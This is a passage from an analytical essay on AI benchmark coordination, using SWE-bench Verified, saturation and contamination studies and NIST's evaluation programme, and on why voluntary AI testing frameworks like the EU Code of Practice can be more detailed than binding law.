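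Network effects also make a test's popularity weaker evidence of its quality. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) selected benchmarks to check partly from five developers' release reports, keeping those that at least two reports cited, on the assumption that the developers had chosen them independently. But the second developer may have reported a test mainly because the first one did.

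### Shared software

Shared software also makes it much easier for a company to get a test running. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect as open-source software in 2024. An evaluator writes a test in Inspect as three parts: a dataset of questions, a "solver" that prompts the model or runs it as an agent, and a "scorer" that grades the result. The evaluator can then test a different model by changing one setting. A companion library contains ready-made versions of many public benchmarks.

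Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is meant more for companies that build applications on other developers' models. (It is unrelated to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.) Moonshot combines benchmarks with red-teaming, and packages a dataset and its scoring method as a "recipe" that others can reuse. Neither tool requires anyone to run a particular test.

But companies' choice between tests does depend on which ones are ready-made. Suppose test B comes with Inspect, while the work of setting up test A from scratch lowers A's value to a company by 3, to 2 + 10*p*. The share of peers that must report A before the company prefers it then rises from 40% to 55%. If a volunteer adds A to the library, the share falls back to 40%, even though A is no better as a test.

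Coding benchmarks especially depend on this kind of work, because every problem needs the right versions of other software. For SWE-bench Verified, which CAISI used on GLM-5.2, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators built a program that runs each problem in a container with the software it needs. The test is still expensive to run. Anthropic reported that many successful attempts took hundreds of steps and more than 100,000 tokens.

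Even with the same software, scores depend on the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that one model's results could vary by up to 29.8 percentage points between scaffolds, more than the spread among the top thirty entries. The maintainers of SWE-bench now default to a view in which every model runs in the same simple scaffold.

Developers also seem to copy each other's choice of tests more readily than each other's reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report included some of the recommended details, but a few were missing from all three. The researchers thought developers could improve considerably just by learning from their peers.

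### The rise and replacement of SWE-bench Verified

Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, with 2,294 Python problems. OpenAI wanted to use it to track how well models could act on their own, but found that many problems were unfair. In one, the hidden tests required the exact wording of a warning that the problem description never mentioned.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people checking each one. The screening removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI selected 500 from the rest. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published the new version on August 13, 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original.

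In October 2024 Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet that solved 49% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, beating the previous best of 45%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the benchmark's popularity: it used real engineering tasks, it left plenty of room for improvement, and it tested a whole agent instead of a model alone. Those reasons would apply even if no rival used the test, but Anthropic could claim a record only because others had published their scores.

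A year later, InfoQ put the benchmark in a headline, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Tops SWE-Bench Verified, Extends Coding Focus beyond 30 Hours* (2025). *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) calls SWE-bench the "de facto evaluation standard" for coding agents.

By then the top scores were getting closer together. The best result rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that the leading agents all solved 285 of the problems and all failed 51, so their results differed on only the other 164.

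On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which comes from the data company Scale AI and has 731 public problems in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

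In the *SLR-Eval* survey, all six developers reported results on Pro in a total of 20 releases, and five reported results on Verified in a total of 16. Some of those 16 releases came out before OpenAI's announcement, so the count doesn't show how many developers ignored its advice. CAISI was still using Verified in April.

Pro stopped being useful even faster, as the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then checked the test and estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro as well and asked experienced software developers to write new tests.

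This history fits the coordination example, but it would look much the same if each developer had independently decided that SWE-bench was the best test available. The evidence for a network effect would be stronger if a developer kept reporting a test it considered flawed because its rivals still reported it.

When leading developers stop reporting a common test, later entrants can be left without scores to compare with their own. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics on which Indian models get their strongest results. Leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so there is a good reason to drop it. But a developer may also leave out a test for strategic reasons, and outsiders often can't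 tell why it was dropped.

The common coding tests also resemble each other. According to *SLR-Eval*, 24 of the 26 benchmarks specify what the software should do and check whether it does. None evaluates whether the requested behavior is a good idea. When the researchers asked agents to find and fix weaknesses in 58 real design proposals, the best scored 0.447 out of 1. The researchers were promoting their own benchmark, but they identified a skill that customers can't compare using the usual scores.

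### How common saturation is

Most tests never become common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents from major developers. They then studied 60 benchmarks, including many of the most used, and judged 29 highly saturated.

Their saturation index compares the scores of the best and fifth-best models. It equals exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the two scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty, and they count 0.7 or more as high.

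The result depends heavily on how they estimate the uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the best model scores 81% on 500 questions and the fifth best scores 78%, their method gives an index of 0.94, which is very high. The usual standard error for 500 independent questions gives 0.25, which is low. When they tried the usual method on their own data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking changed little. The "nearly half" finding is therefore much less solid than their ranking of the benchmarks.

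### Training to the test

NIST's *New Report*, about statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. If a test is public and never changes, developers can raise a model's accuracy on the test without raising its accuracy on the wider range by the same amount.

Developers may train a model on a test's solutions by accident. SWE-bench problems and their solutions, for example, come from public websites that developers use for training data. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to 20% of the problems and can solve 55% of the others. It would score 64%, higher than a better model that has memorized none and can solve 60%.

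Choosing between versions of a model can inflate its score even without a leak. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that are all equally good, with a true success rate of 75%, and releases the one that does best on a 500-problem test. If the scores vary independently, with a standard error of 1.9 points, the released version will score about 78.6% on average. A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. This may teach the model something useful, but its score will probably rise more than its ability.

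OpenAI tested for leaks directly by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID. GPT-5 had been given the solutions and could have given them away, so OpenAI used another AI judge to check whether it had done so in the strongest cases.

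These results show that the models had seen some of the problems. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

Another part of the audit gives a rough idea of the highest score a model could fairly get. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could fairly pass those 82 problems, the maximum would be 83.6%.

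But a co-creator of SWE-bench put the best score at 93.9% in *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's announcement. A model with that score must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed problems. It may have remembered the solutions or guessed what the hidden tests required. The audit may also have been too strict. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

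### Hiding the questions

NIST is trying to prevent leaks by keeping test data away from developers. On July 24, NIST (2026) published a road map for its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which invites organisations to submit unpublished datasets and developers to submit models. NIST runs the models on the same data, scores them in the same way and publishes the results and their uncertainty on a leaderboard. Taking part is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules.

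The first three tasks in NIST's evaluation programme concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme is starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks may not carry over to others, and it eventually wants hundreds of tasks.

AITE has the same coordination problem as any new test. It launched with results from a single model, so the next developer to join will have only one other model to compare its own with. NIST plans to test open-source models, which could fill the leaderboard before the developers of closed models decide whether to take part.

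Hidden data may not keep a test useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but they had only four private ones. Even if hiding the data cut the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least two of the four were saturated. A benchmark can also saturate because models have really mastered the task. The main purpose of hidden data is to make the scores more believable.

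Keeping a test secret doesn't stop developers from choosing between versions of a model, either. A developer that could submit 20 versions and keep the best would gain the same 3.6 points on a hidden 500-problem test as on a public one. Limiting the number of submissions would help.

As with the classified government tests, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI found the flaws in both SWE-bench tests by having people read the problems and their hidden tests. The Princeton researchers who commented on NIST's draft found wrong answers in τ-bench, a public customer service benchmark. Agents that had confidently solved a task looked overconfident because the answer key was wrong. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures. If an AITE dataset had similar errors, only NIST and the organisation that supplied the data could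 notice them.

Outsiders also can't repeat the test or study the results closely. *Coding Agents Have Converged* relied on SWE-bench's published results for every entry on every problem. In its road map, NIST promises scores for each dataset and task but doesn't mention results for individual questions. NIST could publish those results under code numbers without revealing the questions, and outsiders could then see whether the top models were failing on the same ones.

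### Whether evaluations are standards

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, reported its own models' scores on it, advised rivals to stop using it and recommended a successor. No standards body was involved. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that people wrongly treat tests like this as standards, which shifts power to the companies that design them.

In their account, people accept a standards body's technical standard partly because experts in the subject and the groups it affects help write it and have to reach some form of consensus. Evaluations then check whether a product meets the standard. In AI, companies often publish the evaluation before anyone has agreed on what a model should be able to do or which harms it should avoid. If officials treat the evaluation as a standard anyway, its designers look like experts on child safety or elections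 as well as on AI, and decisions about these subjects move away from regulators and specialists. Because nobody has agreed on which tests to use, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

One of their examples is testimony to the US Senate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aeroplanes and cars, said that testing AI was in its infancy, and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation, but it could equally be a request for the tests that regulation would need. Much of their evidence consists of statements like this one, which show how companies and officials justify evaluations, but not that evaluations led a regulator to give up a rule.

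The best reply to Abdu and Jacobs is that formal standards are too slow. An ISO/IEC standard takes about three years, so a committee that started when SWE-bench Verified came out would finish around August 2027. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark after 18 months. If companies and researchers didn't design tests themselves, there would often be no common test.

Companies also influence formal standards. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that powerful firms sometimes push for complicated standards to keep competitors out, and that since the 1980s small groups of companies have written standards without consulting more widely. OpenAI's influence over SWE-bench was limited, since Anthropic could beat OpenAI on a test that OpenAI had helped to create.

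I find this reply convincing for a test of whether a model can repair software, because if developers choose a bad test, the rankings are misleading for a while and then someone writes another. I find it much less convincing for a test of whether a chatbot is safe for children, because whoever writes the questions also decides which harms count, and parents have no say.

Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before the tests and the public to be represented in writing both, but they don't object to evaluation itself. One way to meet these demands and still move quickly would be to let researchers and companies revise the tests every few months, while a public body decides which harms to test for and what results are acceptable. Those decisions go out of date much more slowly than a set of coding problems, so it would matter less if they took three years.

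## Why a non-binding framework can be detailed

If a public body chose the goals while researchers and companies kept revising the tests, most of the detail would end up in documents that nobody has to follow. That may seem odd, because people usually associate fine detail with contracts and tax codes, where a badly worded clause can cost someone money. A detailed text also takes a lot of work to write, and a company can ignore a voluntary one however careful the wording.

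### Whether non-binding texts are usually vague

Lawyers often take vague wording as a sign that an agreement isn't binding, as the legal scholar Oscar Schachter observed of international agreements in 1977 (cited in Koremenos, *What's Left Out and Why?*, 2012). Some scholars even define soft law as agreements so imprecise that a wide range of conduct counts as compliance.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, reject that definition and treat soft law as non-binding whether its wording is vague or exact. One reason they give for why governments negotiate an agreement at length and then declare it non-binding is that breaking a non-binding promise has milder consequences. They don't use this to explain why governments write exact terms, but the reasoning extends naturally to wording. If the consequences of a breach are mild, a government risks less by promising something exact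 or ambitious.

Two 1988 agreements on air pollution illustrate this. In Sofia, European and North American governments signed a binding protocol to hold their nitrogen oxide emissions at roughly 1987 levels. Twelve of the European governments also signed a non-binding declaration to cut theirs by about 30% by 1998. Both texts had numbers and dates, but the non-binding one was far more ambitious. Several of the twelve later missed the target.

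Guzman and Meyer also discuss SALT II, an arms control treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both countries followed its detailed limits voluntarily for several years. Weak sanctions can't explain the treaty's detail, because the negotiators had expected it to be binding.

The argument that a voluntary framework can be more detailed than a law rests on five premises:

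1. Breaking a voluntary commitment costs less, so companies can accept more exact ones.
2. The authors can revise a voluntary text quickly when a detail goes out of date.
3. The authors often know the tests better than legislators do.
4. Buyers, auditors and engineers need criteria they can check.
5. Companies that dislike a detail can stay out, so the authors don't have to water it down for them.

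The five premises may not all hold for every framework, and even when they do, the drafters don't have to write a detailed text. The White House Accord is voluntary but fits on one page.

### The cost of a breach

Suppose a detailed testing requirement is worth $1 million to a company because it settles arguments with customers and saves staff from inventing their own method. It also creates a 20% chance of an accidental breach, such as a test that finishes late. Whether the company accepts the requirement depends on how much a breach would cost.

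| | Breach brings a $15 million fine | Breach costs $500,000 in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the detail | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost of a breach | $3 million | $100,000 |
| Net result | Loses $2 million | Gains $900,000 |

The company would refuse the requirement in a law but accept it in a voluntary framework. It would break even at a penalty of $5 million.

Guzman and Meyer's version of this argument concerns the parties' combined losses. If one government retaliates against another for a breach, or stops trusting it, the offender loses something that nobody else gains. Stronger sanctions prevent some breaches but increase the combined loss from those that still occur. Guzman's *The Design of International Agreements* describes the same trade-off for any feature that makes a commitment more credible. A fine is different because the public receives the money the company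 loses. The example therefore explains what a company will accept, but it doesn't show that society is better off with small penalties.

How detailed an agreement can be also depends more on the size of the penalty for breaking it than on whether it is formally binding. In a random sample of 234 registered international agreements, Koremenos found formal provisions for punishment in only 77. A government might accept very exact terms in a binding treaty if it expects no serious consequences for breaking them.

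The best objection to this premise is that exact rules can be easier to obey. With a vague duty, the company might face a 30% chance that a regulator disagrees with its interpretation. At $15 million per breach, the vague duty would cost an expected $4.5 million, compared with $3 million for the exact one. A company that can't avoid the law would then prefer the exact version, even before counting the $1 million the detail is worth. This preference is probably one reason tax codes are so long.

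Exact wording makes a breach less likely when a company would otherwise misunderstand its duty, but more likely when the company understands the duty and can't always meet it, for instance because nobody knows how long it will take to test a new kind of model. The second situation is common in AI testing, so the premise that detail makes breaches more likely is more plausible there than in a settled field like tax.

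Anthropic accidentally breached its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to testing its models at least every three months. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It paid no fine, and the disclosure probably did little harm to its reputation.

California's maximum penalty for a developer that breaks its own framework is $1 million. If a breach also costs the developer $500,000 in reputation, as in the example, a 20% chance of breach has an expected cost of at most $300,000. The developer would then drop only the details it values at less than that amount. The California law gives developers some reason to be vague, but a much weaker one than a $15 million fine would.

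The minor consequences of a breach also mean that a detailed promise may not achieve much. Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, judge agreements by how much they change behaviour in ways that help to solve the problem. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, argues that countries comply so well with environmental agreements mainly because they promise so little. In 1985, for example, European governments agreed to cut sulphur emissions to 30% below their 1980 levels within eight years. Several met this target almost as soon as they signed, because they were already regulating sulphur to clean up the air in their cities.

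The 30% target was exact but not demanding for those countries. Similarly, a voluntary AI framework might describe in detail what the leading developers already do. It could still help a newcomer that doesn't know how to test its models, or a buyer comparing two sellers, but it would be unlikely to change the leaders' behaviour.

Victor also gives a reason to doubt that governments can write detailed commitments first and add enforcement later. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed on most of their commitments before they settled how to deal with violations. The countries that feared strong enforcement then accepted only a weak procedure. AI developers that accepted a detailedText on the understanding that it was voluntary would have the same reason to resist penalties.

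### Why the EU Code has no performance indicators

The EU's Code of Practice is a good test of the first premise because it is voluntary but attached to a binding law. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, codes of practice can include key performance indicators where appropriate. One such indicator might be the share of a company's evaluations that an outsider reproduced.

Four months before the final Code came out, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the draft contained no such indicators and that none should be expected in the final version. They had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They still wanted some detail, since one of their drafting principles was that "Measures should be specific" enough for companies to understand how to meet them.

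The third draft of the Code had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The final version still has many exact requirements, such as five random samples from each relevant evaluation and 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. But the drafters left out numbers for judging how well a company had done.

Fear of fines could explain this. The AI Office checks whether signatories follow the Code, so a company that missed an indicator would have handed the regulator evidence against itself. However, breaking a commitment in the Code isn't in itself a ground for a fine. Suppose the company in the earlier example signs a code like this one, and only some of its accidental breaches lead to the $15 million fine. If *q* is the probability that a breach does so, the expected cost of the detail is

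0.2 × (*q* × $15 million + $500,000)

This reaches $1 million when *q* is 30%, so a company that expects a fine less often than that should still accept the detail. Many companies would probably guess a lower figure, because the AI Office has promised a cooperative approach. However, the largest developers could face fines far above $15 million.

The drafters' own principles suggest other reasons for leaving the indicators out:

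- **Gaming.** They wanted measures that companies couldn't easily circumvent, and proposed to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A company that has to reproduce 90% of its evaluations might run only those that are easy to reproduce.
- **Change.** They wanted the Code to suit later generations of models, and thought it could refer to sources that others keep up to date, such as incident databases and consensus standards.
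- **Alternatives.** They wanted to recognise companies that achieve equal or better safety by less burdensome methods. A fixed indicator could count against a company that had found a better way.

The drafters also assumed that few models would pose systemic risk and that few companies would make them. An exact rule takes effort to write but saves effort each time someone applies it. With so few companies to supervise, the AI Office can read their reports and judge each one separately, so it gains less from setting one number for all of them.

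These explanations are hard to separate. The drafters left indicators out of the whole Code, including the parts on transparency and copyright. That fits a general wish for simplicity slightly better than a fear of fines for unsafe models, but those parts are also linked to legal duties. The Code is therefore weak evidence that binding law makes a framework less detailed, and the exact deadlines that remain in it suggest that some detail is still possible.

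### Revising the text

A detailed text goes out of date faster than a vague one, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge in their defence of private standards. "Test to the state of the art" can stay in a law for decades, but "use SWE-bench Verified" would have been poor advice within two years. Suppose a framework contains 50 exact details, and each has a 10% chance of becoming outdated in any year. With revisions every three years, about 14 of the details will be outdated just before each revision, compared with two or three if revisions come every six months.

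Laws usually change slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that this was before AI agents came into wide use. They argue that the Act fits agents poorly because it assumes an AI system's risks stay fairly stable once the system is on the market. If legislators had written detailed tests into the Act in 2021, those tests would not have been designed for agents.

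Guzman and Meyer offer a second reason revision is easier without legal force. A government may break a rule to take advantage of others that keep it, or to persuade them that the rule should change. It suffers less for either kind of breach when the rule is soft law. Governments should therefore prefer soft law when they are unsure whether today's rule will still suit them, and when they expect to gain more from useful changes than they lose from cheating. OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified resembles a breach meant to change the rule, and OpenAI didn't have to renegotiate anything with its rivals first.

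But voluntary texts aren't always quick to change. An ISO/IEC standard takes about three years, and the AI Office plans to review the EU Code only every two years or so. A binding rule can change faster than either if a legislature lets an agency update it, as New York has done for its frontier AI law. How fast a text can change depends mostly on how many people have to agree, so a developer's own policy is the easiest to revise because one company can do it alone.

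That freedom also lets a company loosen its commitments. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed work. But it also tightened documentation by introducing written reports on each model's capabilities, which the company's leaders would review.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a rushed tester may underestimate a model. But Anthropic had just missed the old deadline, and a company that found testing inconvenient could have made the same change and given the same explanation. In Guzman and Meyer's terms, outsiders can't easily tell a useful amendment from an opportunistic one. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could help by checking whether the less frequent tests were in fact more thorough.

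### Who writes the tests

Mueller and Yoo make the strongest case for letting private standards bodies supply the detail. The technical standards they defend give specific instructions in advance, which makes them closer to what lawyers call rules. Mueller and Yoo therefore warn lawyers not to be misled by the word "standard", which in legal theory means an open-ended test like "reasonable care".

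One argument for voluntary frameworks is that the people who build and use AI systems know most about how those systems fail. Governments struggle to hire such people, since companies have paid new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year. Governments would also need specialists in different fields, because testing a medical system takes different knowledge from testing a self-driving car.

Mueller and Yoo also think governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the police read protected messages. A researcher found serious flaws in the system, few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years. If the law had required the chip, everyone would have had to use the flawed design. When a standard is voluntary, users can choose a better one, as they did when they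 chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks.

This is a good argument for having experts write the framework, but a weaker one for having private organizations write it. Some of the most detailed guidance on AI testing comes from NIST and other government institutes, which evidently have people who understand the tests. NIST can also publish a voluntary draft, collect comments and correct mistakes before anyone relies on it.

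Experts may still write detailed instructions only for the problems they know or care about. In March 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society organisations praised NIST's project but objected that its draft guidance on benchmarks doesn't explain well enough how to test for discrimination (NFHA, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026).

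NFHA had tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended homes to buyers, including whether they steered buyers towards particular areas because of race. It concluded that the most important decisions came at the beginning, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator could follow every later instruction and still miss the discrimination. When NFHA's staff checked the raw data by hand, they also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

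The organisations want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to examine two kinds of discrimination: giving different answers to otherwise identical requests from people of, for example, different races, and applying the same rule to everyone but producing worse results for one group. They also ask NIST to recommend what to do if a test reveals harm, which the draft leaves open.

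NIST lets evaluators choose their own objective, so a property company can test a model for discrimination, but it would get much less help with that than with measuring the model's general ability. Several of the organisations' requests also use words like "require" and "mandatory". NIST can't impose requirements through voluntary guidance, but it could still supply the missing method.

Mueller and Yoo accept much of this criticism in principle. They note that a benchmark for bias contains a judgment about how much discrimination is acceptable, and that civil society groups often lack the time and money to help write standards. Large companies employ specialists who do little else. They also admit that companies might prefer whichever standards body asks least of them.

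They respond that public regulation has the same weakness. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups had. They also suggest ways to make standards bodies fairer, such as financial support for underrepresented groups and a rule that each group of participants has to reach its own consensus. Under that rule, ten companies couldn't prevail just by outnumbering two civil rights organisations.

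The comparison is convincing for technical questions, such as how many attempts to give a model. But how much discrimination to tolerate and which harms a chatbot for children should avoid are questions of values, and the companies with the most expertise would also bear the cost of strict answers. Industry can capture regulators too, but voters can at least replace the politicians who appoint them.

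### Criteria that someone can check

A court can decide what a law requires when two companies disagree, but a voluntary framework usually has no court, so its wording has to settle more questions in advance. Similarly, Koremenos argues that a treaty with extremely precise wording may not need a procedure for settling disputes about interpretation.

This helps to explain why the EU Code can rely so heavily on words like "appropriate" and "adequate". The AI Office can ask a company what it did and decide whether that was good enough. Nobody has that role for the international network's guide, so an evaluator who read only that the tuning set should be "appropriate" would have no one to ask what that meant. The guide instead gives a range, "typically 70 to 80% of the questions", which an evaluator can apply without further guidance.

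Small companies probably benefit most from a detailed framework. Mueller and Yoo argue that vague legal duties are especially hard on them, because large companies can hire specialists to work out what a duty means and small ones often can't. A start-up with two engineers may prefer a long checklist to a short principle, even though the checklist looks like more work.

The usual objection is that people end up checking whatever is easy to check. This is a serious problem for the usefulness of the detail, but it doesn't count against the premise, which is about why authors include it.

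If the premise is right, frameworks should be detailed when someone has to use them to check something, and vague when their main purpose is an announcement. The cases in earlier sections mostly fit. Engineers use NIST's draft to run tests, and auditors use AIUC-1 to decide whether to certify an agent. The White House Accord got its dates only after the signing ceremony, once a task force was following up on it. Because these cases were already known, they test the premise less strongly than a prediction about a new framework would.

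### Letting companies stay out

Authors who need everyone's agreement have to drop whatever anyone finds unacceptable. Suppose six companies are negotiating a text and each has an independent 20% chance of rejecting a particular detail. If all six must agree, the detail stays in with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so only two or three of ten such details would remain on average. If companies can decline to sign, the authors can keep any one detail and expect four or five of the six to accept it.

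Victor cites Arild Underdal, who called this problem in international cooperation the "law of the least ambitious program". The 1988 declaration on nitrogen oxides avoided it because the twelve governments didn't need the others' consent. The EU Code at least partly avoided it too, because it didn't need Meta's signature.

Voluntary texts don't always have this advantage. Standards bodies normally work by consensus, which Mueller and Yoo explain means that no important group keeps up its opposition to a substantial issue, even if agreement isn't unanimous. A large company can therefore weaken a standard that it would be free to ignore. Drafters who want an impressive list of signatories also have to please them. The White House may have cared more about getting six famous companies to sign than about the content of the text.

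A demanding framework may also attract only the companies that need it least. If the two careless companies out of six stay away, its detail constrains only the four careful ones. Outsiders can still use the framework to question the other two, as the European Commission does with companies that haven't signed the Code. But that works mainly because those companies have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Without such a law, a company that stays out can ignore the questions.

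### A legal aim and a voluntary method

Legislators can get some of the benefits of both binding and voluntary texts by putting the aim into law and leaving the method to a voluntary document. The EU has long done this for ordinary products. Its toy safety law requires the parts of toys for small children to be too big to swallow or inhale. Under the test in a voluntary standard, a part fails if it fits entirely inside a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide. Manufacturers can use another method, but their toys must still meet the legal requirement.

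The AI Act and its Code divide the work in a similar way. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on people deliberately misusing AI agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. They also warn that leaving so much to companies and to standards bodies in which industry takes part could weaken the rules. The arrangement depends on the law's aim being clear enough that someone can tell whether a method achieves it.

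The toy standard sets a pass mark, which most AI frameworks lack. It could do so because legislators had already decided that no part should choke a child, and the limit then depended on the size of a child's throat. The Code had no such decision to build on, because Article 55 doesn't specify how much systemic risk may remain.

### Why pass marks are harder to agree on

The first premise holds much better for procedures than for pass marks. A company that fails to keep two sets of questions apart can apologise and rerun the test. But suppose a framework includes a rule to hold back any model that scores above 30% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons. If a release is worth $200 million and the model has a 20% chance of exceeding the limit, accepting the rule costs the company an expected $40 million, even if nobody fines it.

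Ignoring the limit would cost the company only the $500,000 in reputation from the earlier example, so a company that didn't take the promise seriously would be tempted to break it. A company that did would hesitate to make it, because weak sanctions make exact procedures easier to accept but don't reduce the loss from holding back a valuable model.

Quick revision is also less attractive for a pass mark than for a test procedure. Nearly everyone benefits when a procedure is updated to use better elicitation techniques. But a company that can change its pass mark quickly can do so just after a model has failed, so outsiders have good reason to want the mark to stay fixed. Expertise also doesn't settle where the mark should be, just as it doesn't settle how much discrimination to tolerate.

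Pass marks also divide companies more sharply than test procedures do. Before anyone runs a test, developers can agree on how to run it without knowing whose models will do badly. But if they already know roughly how their models perform, each can tell from a proposed pass mark whether it will be able to sell its product. Those that expect to fail can stay out, even though the pass mark was meant to stop their models.

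The need for checkable criteria is the exception, because it favours pass marks. A buyer would rather know whether a product is good enough than read a long account of how the seller tested it. This fits the payment card standard and AILuminate, which both help people judge other companies' systems and both set numerical limits.

A legislature could itself set the limit for risks that buyers don't pay for. For example, it could prohibit a model from giving a novice more than a stated amount of extra help with making a biological weapon, and leave evaluators to design the trial that measures that help.
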